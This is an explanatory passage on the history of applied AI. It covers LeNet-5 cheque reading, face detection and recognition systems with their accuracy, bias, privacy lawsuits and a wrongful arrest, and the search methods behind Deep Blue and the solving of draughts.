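The new system reduced the number of cheques left for clerks by almost half without a noticeable increase in mistakes. But a 1% error rate in this test is only about six cheques, so the test could not have detected a small change in accuracy. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger network trained on more data, better use of the grammar, and a design that made the hand-written rules easier to test and adjust.

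This comparison used printed cheques, so it doesn't measure performance on handwriting. According to LeCun and colleagues, the system for handwritten and personal cheques was based on earlier software that made only limited use of the graph design. The clearest measured success of the full design in their paper was therefore on printed amounts.

### How many American cheques did it read?

Companies that assemble equipment for banks tested the reader in 1995 and found it better than its commercial rivals. NCR, a maker of banking equipment that then belonged to AT&T, built it into its cheque-reading machines, and several American banks used them from June 1996. AT&T soon made NCR a separate company. LeCun recalls that losing the main outlet for the research was one reason the group's handwriting work seemed to have reached diminishing returns. He turned to compressing scanned documents.

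Accounts of LeNet-5 often repeat the claim that it read 10% or more of all American cheques. A 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues puts the share at over 10% by the late 1990s but cites no source. LeCun gave "an estimated 10 percent" on an old university home page, and between 10% and 20% for the early 2000s in *Biographical Sketch*. All three statements come from people who helped to develop the system or from their co-authors, and none explains how the share was estimated.

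The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, collected about 67 million cheques per business day in 2000. Other cheques never passed through it, so 10% of the national total must have been more than 6.7 million a day. LeCun and colleagues say in the abstract of their 1998 paper that the system read several million cheques a day, which is close enough to make the 10% claim plausible.

Other accounts by the same developers, including Bottou and Le Cun's in 2005, give a figure of millions of cheques a month. Even 10% of the cheques the Federal Reserve collected would have been about 140 million a month. If the developers' monthly figure is right, the system's share was probably much smaller than 10%.

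### Cheque reading in 2025 and 2026

Machines now read cheques much better, but Americans write far fewer of them. According to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*, Americans made 9.2 billion cheque payments in 2024, worth $24.45 trillion. Cheques made up 4% of non-cash payments, down from 59% in 2000. The average cheque was for $2,653, nearly three times the 2000 figure, so a misread amount can cost more. The Federal Reserve itself collected 2.8 billion cheques in 2025, or 11.2 million per business day, about a sixth of the number in 2000.

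The US government is trying to reduce the number of paper cheques further. PYMNTS's *Executive Order Seeks Faster Safer 175 Billion Dollars Government Disbursements* (2025) describes an order by President Donald Trump to move government payments to electronic methods. The Treasury processed 116 million paper cheques in the 2024 fiscal year.

Large banks still need to read cheques in bulk. J.P. Morgan Payments processed more than 130 million in 2025, according to *JPMorgan’s AI robot boasts 99% accuracy in check, document processing* (Trivedi, 2026). It uses a robot developed with the document company Ripcord to handle the mail at one of the sites where it receives payments by post.

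OrboGraph, which sells cheque-processing software, says in *Operationalizing AI in Check* that the combination of rules and a neural network it introduced in 1999 performed at 60% to 75% on handwritten amounts and was the best on the market for several years. OrboGraph's *AI Self Learning and Deep Learning* says its current software can read more than 99% of the main fields on cheques, which would leave clerks fewer than one field in a hundred to type in. It puts the software's accuracy at 99.5% to 99.9%, depending on whether the fields are printed or handwritten.

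Reading an amount correctly doesn't show that the cheque is genuine. PYMNTS's *Fed Signals Shift as Washington Targets Paper Checks* cites a survey in which 63% of organisations experienced cheque fraud in 2024. OrboGraph offers fraud detection as a separate product, with its own success rates.

### How much was specific to cheques

Some parts of the AT&T system were more specific to cheques than others. The rules for finding the amount and the grammar of valid amounts were useful for little else. LeNet-5 was more general because it had learned digits, letters and punctuation from many sources. The program that combined graphs was more general still, and took only a few hundred lines of code. LeCun and colleagues kept it separate from the rules about cheques, so they needed little new code for the business-cheque reader, and most of that code adapted an older segmentation program.

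To read the date on the same cheque, a developer could probably have kept LeNet-5 and the graph program, but would have needed a new grammar and new rules for finding the field. Reading the legal amount would have required bigger changes, because that amount is spelled out in words, often in joined-up writing, and LeNet-5 recognised one character at a time.

The training method had come from other tasks. Speech researchers had trained recognisers on whole words or sentences instead of separate sounds. LeCun's group developed related methods for words written with an electronic pen, and then applied them to cheques. The group could not reuse the trained pen reader, because its network took the direction and curvature of each stroke as input, and a scanned cheque does not record these. It had to train a different network for the banks.

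## Recognising faces and tagging photographs

At the end of 2010, Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in its users' photographs. A social network has hundreds of millions of members, new ones join every day, and the software may have only a few pictures of each. A practical system therefore can't have a separate output for each person, the way the Bell Labs network had one for each digit.

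Work on faces covers three tasks:

- **Detection** means finding out whether an image contains a face, and where.
- **Verification** means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A passport gate does this when it compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport.
- **Identification** means searching a collection of known people, called a gallery, for the person in a picture.

A camera that draws a box around each face is only detecting faces. Tagging a photograph requires identification, which means working out whose face it is from among many people. This is much harder to do reliably than verification, which checks whether a face belongs to one particular person, even though both can use the same neural network.

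### Finding the face

The best-known early face detector scans a small window across the image at many positions and sizes. Almost none of these windows contain a face, so the detector has to discard the empty ones quickly. Viola and Jones (2001) did this without a neural network in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*.

Their detector compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. To make the comparison fast, the program first calculates an "integral image", which stores at each point the total brightness of the pixels above it and to its left. It can then find the total for any rectangle from four stored numbers. It takes the bottom-right value, subtracts the top-right and bottom-left values, and adds the top-left value back because the subtractions removed that area twice.

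A training procedure called AdaBoost selects the most useful rectangle comparisons. After each choice, it gives more weight to the examples that the detector still gets wrong, so that the next comparison helps correct those errors. The detector then applies the comparisons in a series of stages, called a cascade, and drops a window as soon as it fails a stage. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, the full cascade keeps about 90% of faces (0.99¹⁰) but only about six in a million other windows (0.3¹⁰).

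The detector ran at 15 frames per second, and Viola and Jones reported detection rates comparable to those of the best earlier systems. They presented it as a general method for detecting objects. A developer could train a new cascade to find another kind of object, but a cascade trained on faces finds only faces and can't tell whose they are.

### DeepFace step by step

Researchers at Facebook and Tel Aviv University built a system for the next step, comparing the faces. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes its four stages after detection: alignment, a neural network, an embedding and a comparison.

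Alignment adjusts the picture so that the face appears to point forward. The software marks six points around the eyes, nose and mouth, and uses them to rotate, scale and shift the picture. This doesn't correct for a head turned to one side, so the software then marks 67 points and matches them to the corresponding points on an average three-dimensional face. It estimates the camera's angle from the match, divides the picture into triangles between the points, and warps each triangle to where it would appear from the front.

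The neural network receives the aligned face as a colour image of 152 by 152 pixels. Its first layers are convolutional, like those of the digit readers, but the next three have a different set of filters at every position. In an aligned face the eyes are always in about the same place, so a filter for the area around the eyebrows doesn't need to work near the mouth. The network therefore does without most of the weight sharing that had helped with digits. As a result, it has more than 120 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the digit-reading version of LeNet-5.

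To train so many parameters, the team used 4.4 million labelled Facebook photographs of 4,030 people. The network had one output for each person and learned by backpropagation to name the person in each picture. On more recent photographs of the same people, it gave the wrong name 8.74% of the time. When the team kept all 4,030 people but trained on only a tenth of the photographs, the error rate rose to 20.7%.

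To compare new faces, the system discards the final layer, which assigns those names, and keeps the 4,096 numbers that fed into it. These numbers form an embedding, a list that represents an input in such a way that similar inputs have similar lists. Two pictures of the same person tend to produce similar lists even if that person was not in the training set. Taigman and colleagues checked by name that none of the 4,030 people in the training set appeared in their test collections. Learning to name one group of people therefore helped the network compare strangers, but this transfer was limited to faces.

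For the simplest comparison, the software scales both lists to length 1, multiplies their corresponding numbers, and adds the products. A total above a threshold counts as a match. This method was 95.92% accurate on the main test collection without training on it. Accuracy rose to 97.00% when the software learned from the collection's own pairs how much weight to give each number. Alignment contributed a great deal, as accuracy was 94.3% with only the flat, six-point correction and 87.9% with no alignment.

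### The comparison with people

The test collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, consists of photographs of celebrities from the web. The standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which show the same person, so guessing would score 50%. DeepFace scored 97.35% at best, by combining several networks, and people scored 97.53%. That is about 159 mistakes for DeepFace and 148 for people. The difference is smaller than the standard error of DeepFace's score, so the test could not show that people were better.

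The people in this comparison saw tightly cropped faces. People shown the whole photographs, including hair and background, had scored 99.20%. Taigman and colleagues note that about 75% of the collection's subjects were men and that professional photographers took most of the pictures. DeepFace's score was good evidence that it could match fairly clear pictures of celebrities about as well as people could from the face alone, but much weaker evidence about blurred images or groups that rarely appeared in the test.

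### FaceNet and the triplet loss

DeepFace learned its embedding indirectly, by learning to name people. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) at Google trained a convolutional network directly to produce a good embedding. The network reduced each face to a list of 128 numbers, again scaled to length 1. The distance between two lists measures how different the faces are.

Training uses three pictures at a time. The anchor and the positive show the same person, and the negative shows someone else. The loss for one such triplet is

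loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin, which the team set at 0.2. The loss is zero only when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, with the anchor at (1, 0), the positive at (0.80, 0.60) and the negative at (0.75, −0.66). The squared distance to the positive is 0.20² + 0.60² = 0.40, and the squared distance to the negative is 0.25² + 0.66² = 0.50. The negative is farther away, but by less than the required margin of 0.20, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.10. Suppose that after some training the positive has moved to (0.86, 0.51) and the negative to (0.70, −0.71), while the anchor has not moved. The squared distances are now about 0.28 and 0.59. The formula gives 0.28 − 0.59 + 0.20 = −0.11, which is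 below zero, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network.

Most random triplets have a loss of zero from the start, because two strangers usually look quite different. The training program therefore has to search for difficult ones. But early in training, the hardest negatives can make the network give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by using "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther away than the positive but still within the margin, like the one in the example.

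"FaceNet: A Unified Embedding for Face Recognition and Clustering" describes a system trained on between 100 million and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. It reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, or about 22 mistakes in 6,000 pairs of photographs. At least five of the apparent mistakes came from wrong labels in the test collection, which left little room to measure further improvement.

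Software could now use the same embeddings for several tasks. It could check whether two faces belonged to the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings, identify a face by finding its nearest neighbours in a gallery, or group the pictures in an album by person. A developer could add a new person to the gallery without retraining the network. Each embedding took up only 128 bytes, so one for each of a billion people would fit in 128 gigabytes.

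### Why a large gallery is harder

Lowering the similarity threshold for a match produces more false matches, in which the system accepts two different people as the same, while raising it produces more misses, in which the system fails to match two pictures of one person. Accuracy on 6,000 balanced pairs gives both kinds of error equal weight. In a search of a large gallery, almost every comparison is between two different people, so the false-match rate matters far more.

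If the false-match rate for one comparison is *f* and the gallery contains *N* other people, the expected number of false matches is *f* × *N*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. The table gives both figures for two values of *f*.

| People in gallery | False matches at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one | False matches at 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of at least one |
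|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12,000 | almost 100% | 12 | almost 100% |

A false match rate of one in a million is a demanding standard for verification. The face recognition company ROC (2025) says that NIST, the US standards agency, uses it in border tests. At the same rate, each search of a gallery of 12 million would produce about 12 false matches. To keep the chance of any false match to 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 1.2 billion. Real comparisons are not fully independent, because some people closely resemble relatives or strangers, but the number of false matches still grows with the gallery.

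A stricter threshold also causes more misses. The FaceNet model that scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild was given a harder test on about a million of Google's own images. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a thousand comparisons, it recognised 87.9% of the matching pairs. So DeepFace's 97.35% did not mean it could name a stranger from a database of millions about as well as a person could recognise a friend.

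### Facebook's tag suggestions

Facebook's tagging feature made identification easier by comparing the faces in an uploaded photograph only with those of the user's friends. With 300 friends and a false-match rate of one in 10,000 comparisons, a wrong name would pass the threshold for about 3% of faces. Mistakes also mattered little, because the user could ignore a bad suggestion.

Facebook announced tag suggestions for American users in December 2010, more than three years before the DeepFace paper, and had extended them to most other countries by June 2011. The feature was on by default, but users could turn it off. Facebook made each person's template, a stored list of numbers like an embedding, from pictures in which users had already tagged that person. It withdrew the feature in the European Union in 2012, after a review by the Irish data protection regulator.

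The default led to a costly lawsuit in Illinois. A 2008 state law requires companies to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. Illinois users sued in 2015, arguing that Facebook had done neither. Facebook replied that the users had suffered no concrete harm, but a federal appeals court let the case go ahead as a class action in 2019. The company offered $550 million in January 2020, then raised the offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether it was enough. The judge approved the settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people had made claims, and each was due at least $345.

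In September 2019, Facebook dropped the separate setting for tag suggestions and left a broader face recognition setting off for new users unless they turned it on. More than a third of daily users had opted in by November 2021, when the company, now renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the system down. Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of artificial intelligence, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that the company would delete more than a billion people's templates. He cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention the Illinois settlement.

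The shutdown made Facebook's automatic image descriptions less useful to blind users. The descriptions had named people in about 4% of photographs, and after the change they could give only the number of people. Pesenti called naming friends a valuable feature but said it depended on the kind of broad identification the company was abandoning. Meta planned to continue with narrower uses of face recognition, such as unlocking a device or helping people get back into an account.

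Deleting the templates changed what Meta stored about people, but the company kept the DeepFace software and with it the ability to recognise them. Anyone who has the network and the photographs can remake the templates. The 2014 version of DeepFace took 0.33 seconds to process an image on one processor core. At that speed, a thousand cores could process one photograph for each of a billion people in about four days.

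### Meta's use of face recognition since 2021

Meta's first new uses of face recognition were mostly for security. In October 2024 it announced tests of software that compares the faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures, to catch scams that use their images. It also tested letting people recover locked accounts with a video selfie, which is compared with the account's profile pictures. This second use is verification, since the person has already said which account is theirs. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a case about the face data collected through its old tagging system.

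In 2026 reporters found that Meta had also been preparing to identify people seen through its smart glasses. In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the glasses' companion app contained an unreleased system that Meta called NameTag. Parts of the system had been in the app since January, and people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. In April, Meta had said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing any such feature.

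The security researcher Buchodi gave a more technical account in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (2026). The app contained three face models. When Buchodi manually ran the system on a test photograph, it detected the face, turned it into an embedding of 2,048 numbers and searched an index stored on the phone. When it found a match, it displayed the message "Person Recognized". DeepFace used the same sequence of detection, embedding and comparison. Buchodi found no evidence that the system was active for ordinary users, or that Meta had sent other people's identities to the test account.

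Meta removed the code on 5 June, the day after the first report. In *VICTORY*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited public pressure. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta denied the timing was related. Andy Stone, the company's vice president of communications, had responded to the first report by saying that "the feature does not exist". That was true in that no user could turn it on, but WIRED found that the deleted code included the recognition software itself, the alert for a recognised person and a folder for storing unrecognised faces.

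Meta had also experimented with another company's software. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reported that Meta held a licence for a system from Rank One, now called ROC, covering up to 10 million templates. That is far more than anyone's list of friends would require, although the licence limit does not show how many people Meta intended to include. This system was never active for users either.

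In September 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) reported a lawsuit accusing Meta of extracting face data from Facebook and Instagram photographs to build a facial recognition system for smart glasses. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* described a suit over the same unreleased software, brought by two parents and their children in Illinois and California.

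### Accuracy in NIST's tests

NIST tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit, and its results are the main public record of how well they work. NIST slides by the computer scientist Patrick Grother show how much the algorithms have improved by comparing their results on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs. One gave them a similarity score so low that about 48% of pairs of photographs of different people would have scored at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would have reached.

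Results for large galleries are also good. In NIST's one-to-many report of July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a fixed rate of false positives, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). By August 2026 the French company IDEMIA ranked first in searches of police mugshots, including a gallery of 12 million people. In tests that match border photographs with visa photographs, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported cutting its identification errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company was advertising its own product, but the rankings come from NIST.

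These error rates apply to good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low rates to mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. A security camera usually looks down from a distance at someone who is moving and may be wearing a hat. Accuracy can fall quickly when a face takes up few pixels. At one false match per thousand comparisons, FaceNet recognised 86.4% of matching pairs with the largest images in the test, 79.5% at 80 by 80 pixels, and 37.8% at 40 by 40. It had learned from larger images, and Schroff and colleagues expected training on smaller ones to help. Newer systems do better, but no algorithm can recover details that the camera did not record.

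Error rates also differ between groups of people. In 2019 NIST examined nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most algorithms showed differences by sex, age or race, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data was part of the cause.

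A difference of this size matters most in a search. Suppose a threshold gives one false match per million comparisons for one group and one per 100,000 for another. If the system searches a gallery of 100,000 people from the same group as the person in the picture, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% for the first group and 63% for the second. An error rate averaged across both groups would not show this difference.

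The gap varies between products. NIST (2019) found that some algorithms had no large differences in false positives when searching a gallery, and that the most equitable were also among the most accurate. NIST continues to publish measurements for newer algorithms, and the summary table in its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, gives both kinds of error by age, sex and race. IDEMIA says that its 2026 entry was in the top tier for equal false-positive rates. A buyer therefore needs the results for the particular algorithm, since neither the 2019 averages nor the best current score will describe every system in use.

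### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a database of 49 million photographs for matches to a still from the security video. One possible match was an old driving-licence picture of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb and had nothing to do with the theft. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

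The search system used algorithms from NEC and Rank One, and NEC's have been among the most accurate in NIST's tests. An algorithm can score well in those tests and still fail in a search like this one, where the security image was dark and grainy, unlike a mugshot, and the gallery held 49 million photographs. Even at one false match per million comparisons, a search of that size would produce about 49 false matches.

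The way police use such a search adds to the risk. NIST (2021) distinguishes identification, in which the system returns only candidates above a threshold, from investigation, which has no threshold. In an investigation, the system returns the closest faces it can find, however poor the resemblance, and a person makes the decision. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. A cheque reader with no threshold would likewise give an amount for every cheque, including those it should have passed to a clerk.

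Detroit police had a person check the match, but the check was not independent. They showed a photographic line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams. The software had selected his face because it resembled the man in the video, so another comparison with the same video was likely to repeat the mistake. A postal keyer, by contrast, reads the original address without choosing from the machine's guesses. Evidence of where Williams was at the time of the theft would have been a better test.

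In June 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, estimated that the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. Craig was describing searches with the images police had, so his estimate does not contradict NIST's much lower error rates. Williams sued the city, which agreed in June 2024 to pay $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or on a witness's choice from a line-up that followed directly from such a result.

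## Chess and draughts: winning by search

Adults read postcodes and recognise friends without conscious effort, but playing chess well takes years of study. For much of the twentieth century, researchers therefore considered chess a far better test of whether a machine could think, and hoped that building a strong chess program would teach them how intelligence works. The programs that eventually beat the best players at chess and draughts did so by searching enormous numbers of positions, and many people concluded that these games required less thought than they had supposed.

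### What people expected of a chess machine

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), which credits the remark to a later paper by Simon, explains that people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence because the game seemed to require both patient study and flashes of brilliance.

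In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon conceded that chess programming might have no practical importance in itself, but thought that solving it would help with other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and orchestrating a melody.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 report in The Spokesman-Review, Simon admitted that he had wrongly expected programs to succeed by choosing carefully which moves to consider, as people do, rather than by brute force.

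Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist who wrote about the mind, wrongly predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved this view.

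Researchers often compared chess to the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod made the comparison in 1965. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, later used it as a criticism. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies".

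### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Chess involves no chance, and both players can see the whole position. So in principle, a computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards to find the best move. Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ such lines from the starting position. A machine that calculated a million of them a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

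A practical program searches only a few moves deep, then estimates who is ahead using an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. White's total minus Black's gives the value of the position.

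Suppose White can make three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The table shows the values of the nine resulting positions, with positive numbers favouring White. The lowest number in each row comes from an illustration in Shannon's paper, and the others are made up.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
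| B | −7 | +2 | −3 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so each move is worth the minimum of its row. White chooses the move with the highest value, which is A. Move C could lead to +5, but only if Black blunders. This procedure is called minimax. In a deeper search, the program works back through the tree to the current position, alternating between minimum and maximum at each level.

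Alpha-beta pruning chooses the same move but evaluates fewer positions. Checking all three replies to A shows that White can get at least +1. Black's first reply to B gives −7, so the program skips the other two: Black could always choose the first, which makes B worse than A whatever the others give. The first reply to C gives +3, so the program checks the second, which gives −6, and then skips the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine, but the saving depends on the order. If the program had started with B, then tried C and finally A, it would have had to evaluate all nine.

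Alpha-beta's saving over plain minimax grows quickly with depth. A ply is one move by one player, so a search of *d* plies with *b* moves per position leads to *b*^*d* final positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) gives roughly *b*^(*d*/2) as the number alpha-beta must examine at best. With 35 moves per position and 8 plies, minimax evaluates 35⁸ positions, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta's best case is roughly 35⁴, or 1.5 million, by this approximation and about 3 million by an exact count. A program that always tried the best move first could therefore look about twice as far ahead in the same time. Real programs have to guess which move is best, and often start with captures.

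Stopping the search at a fixed depth can also give a misleading evaluation. If the search ends halfway through an exchange of queens, one side appears to be a queen ahead when it is about to lose its own. Programs therefore use a quiescence search, which keeps searching captures and other violent moves until the position is calm enough to evaluate.

Shannon preferred programs that examined only promising moves, and expected a program that examined every move to be slow and weak. But by the early 1970s, programmers had almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Ensmenger explains that minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and that it played better on every faster computer even if programmers added no new ideas.

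### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wanted to push this speed advantage as far as possible. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of the original goals was to see what would happen if a strong chess machine like the earlier Belle ran a thousand times faster.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine that played in 1997. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips, each able to search between 2 million and 2.5 million positions a second. One processor searched the first few plies and divided the resulting positions among the others. These processors searched a little further and passed their positions to the chips, which usually handled the last four or five plies and the quiescence search.

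During the match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches that lasted more than a minute, with a maximum of 330 million. The often-quoted figure of 200 million is close to its usual speed in quiet positions. At the average speed, a three-minute search covered about 23 billion positions.

In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine every line of play to an average depth of 12.2 plies, or about six moves by each side. When a player had only one good reply to a threat, the program added credit to that line, and it searched lines with enough credit much further. In tests on a smaller version of the machine, the deepest lines reached about 40 plies. The team accepted a shallower search of ordinary moves to allow these extensions, because strong players calculate forced sequences very deeply.

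The evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others combined several facts. To value rooks, for example, the chip checked each column of the board for whether an enemy pawn stood there, what else blocked the way, whether the player's own pawns were in the column, how many rooks it contained and how close it was to the centre. These facts gave 192 possible combinations for each side, each with its own value. A rook near the enemy king could earn a bonus, which shrank as pieces left the board.

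Because the chips calculated all of this in hardware, a more complicated evaluation did not slow the search, but the team could not add a feature without making new chips. They set most of the values by hand, whereas the digit readers at Bell Labs had learned their filters from examples. Automatic methods had a small role. A comparison of different settings by one program showed that the team had undervalued the pawns that shelter a king, so they raised those values before the match.

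For the opening, Deep Blue had a book of about 4,000 positions, prepared mainly by the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and a summary of 700,000 games between strong players. A move that grandmasters had often played with success received a bonus of up to half a pawn, so Deep Blue would choose it unless the search found something clearly better. None of the openings the team prepared specially for Kasparov came up in the match.

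### The match against Kasparov

Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. Campbell and colleagues then more than doubled the number of chips in the machine, but spent most of their time on its evaluation function, adding features to correct weaknesses that Kasparov and Benjamin had exposed. In May 1997 it won the rematch 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

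Deep Blue's six-game match against Kasparov is weak evidence about which player was stronger. The score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 58 points, and Kasparov would have won the match by the same score if he had won the last game instead of losing it. Luck may also have affected the result. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, told CIO's *Twenty years after Deep Blue* that a rare bug made the machine play a random move when it ran out of time in a certain way. Some people think the move gave Kasparov a false idea of what Deep Blue could do, but Campbell called this "just speculation".

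Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* reports that Kasparov and others accused IBM of cheating. IBM soon closed the project, so there was no rematch to settle the argument. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that he would have liked his chances in 1998, but that it was only a matter of time before computers were better. By the time of that essay, a $50 home program could beat most grandmasters. Kasparov later wrote that a chess app on a phone could be stronger than Deep Blue. The doubts about the 1997 result therefore affect only the date at which machines overtook people.

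### Superhuman draughts and solved draughts

A program can beat every human player without playing perfectly. In draughts, which Americans call checkers, a team at the University of Alberta first built a program that could beat every human, then proved about a decade later how the game ends when both sides play perfectly.

An earlier claim that draughts was "solved" grew out of a single game that a program by Arthur Samuel won against a capable player in 1963. The Alberta team began work on a program called Chinook in 1989. In 1992 it narrowly lost a title match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because of illness and died eight months later, so nobody found out which of them was better. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but it still relied on estimates of who was ahead.

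Solving a game means replacing those estimates with a proof. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- An **ultra-weak** solution gives the result of perfect play from the start, without necessarily giving a way to achieve it.
- A **weak** solution also gives a strategy that achieves that result from the start.
- A **strong** solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

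In 2007, researchers announced a weak solution of draughts, showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. Their program can get at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour.

The team worked from both ends of the game. A program first calculated the result of every position with one piece, then used those results to work out the positions with two pieces, and so on up to ten. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions. Calculating the positions with up to eight pieces took seven years, ending in 1996, but only a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

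A second set of programs searched forwards from the start of the game until they reached positions in the database. To prove that Black can draw, they needed only one good move for Black in each position but had to consider every reply by White. For example, Black can open by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13. One of White's replies forces a capture that leads to a proved draw. The programs showed that White does no better with any of the other six replies, so this opening is a draw. They also had to show that no other first move wins for Black.

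Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ of them, or one in five million, because the rest could not affect the result. The proof does not necessarily contain the winning reply to an opponent's losing mistake, so a program can be unbeatable without being the best at beating weaker players.

Nobody has solved chess in this sense. Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, while draughts has only about the square root of that number. Deep Blue beat the world champion even though nobody knew whether perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

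### What carried over from Deep Blue

Very little of Deep Blue itself could be reused. Its chips contained a grid of circuits that acted as a chessboard, and its evaluation function and opening book contained only chess knowledge. It could not have played draughts, although Chinook chose its moves with the same alpha-beta method.

Search also worked in other games with perfect information, but only where a program could look far enough ahead and judge the positions it reached. McCarthy pointed out that a player has about 40 possible moves in a chess position and up to 361 in a Go position, and programs of the time played Go badly.

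IBM said that Deep Blue inspired supercomputers for analysing financial risk, searching large collections of data and simulating molecules, according to The Institute (2021). By that account, other fields gained more from the experience with powerful hardware than from Deep Blue's method of choosing moves. Campbell told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that the huge gains in AI since 1997 had come mostly from machine learning, which Deep Blue had hardly used. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing itself, still used tree search but had no hand-written evaluation function.

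McCarthy thought the race to win tournaments had hurt the science. People ignore most legal moves, reject a move quickly if a similar one has already failed, and divide the board into areas that they can consider separately. Programmers tried the first two methods in early programs but gave them up as computers became faster. McCarthy imagined chess on a board four times as wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of 1997 could not search it deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing power, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

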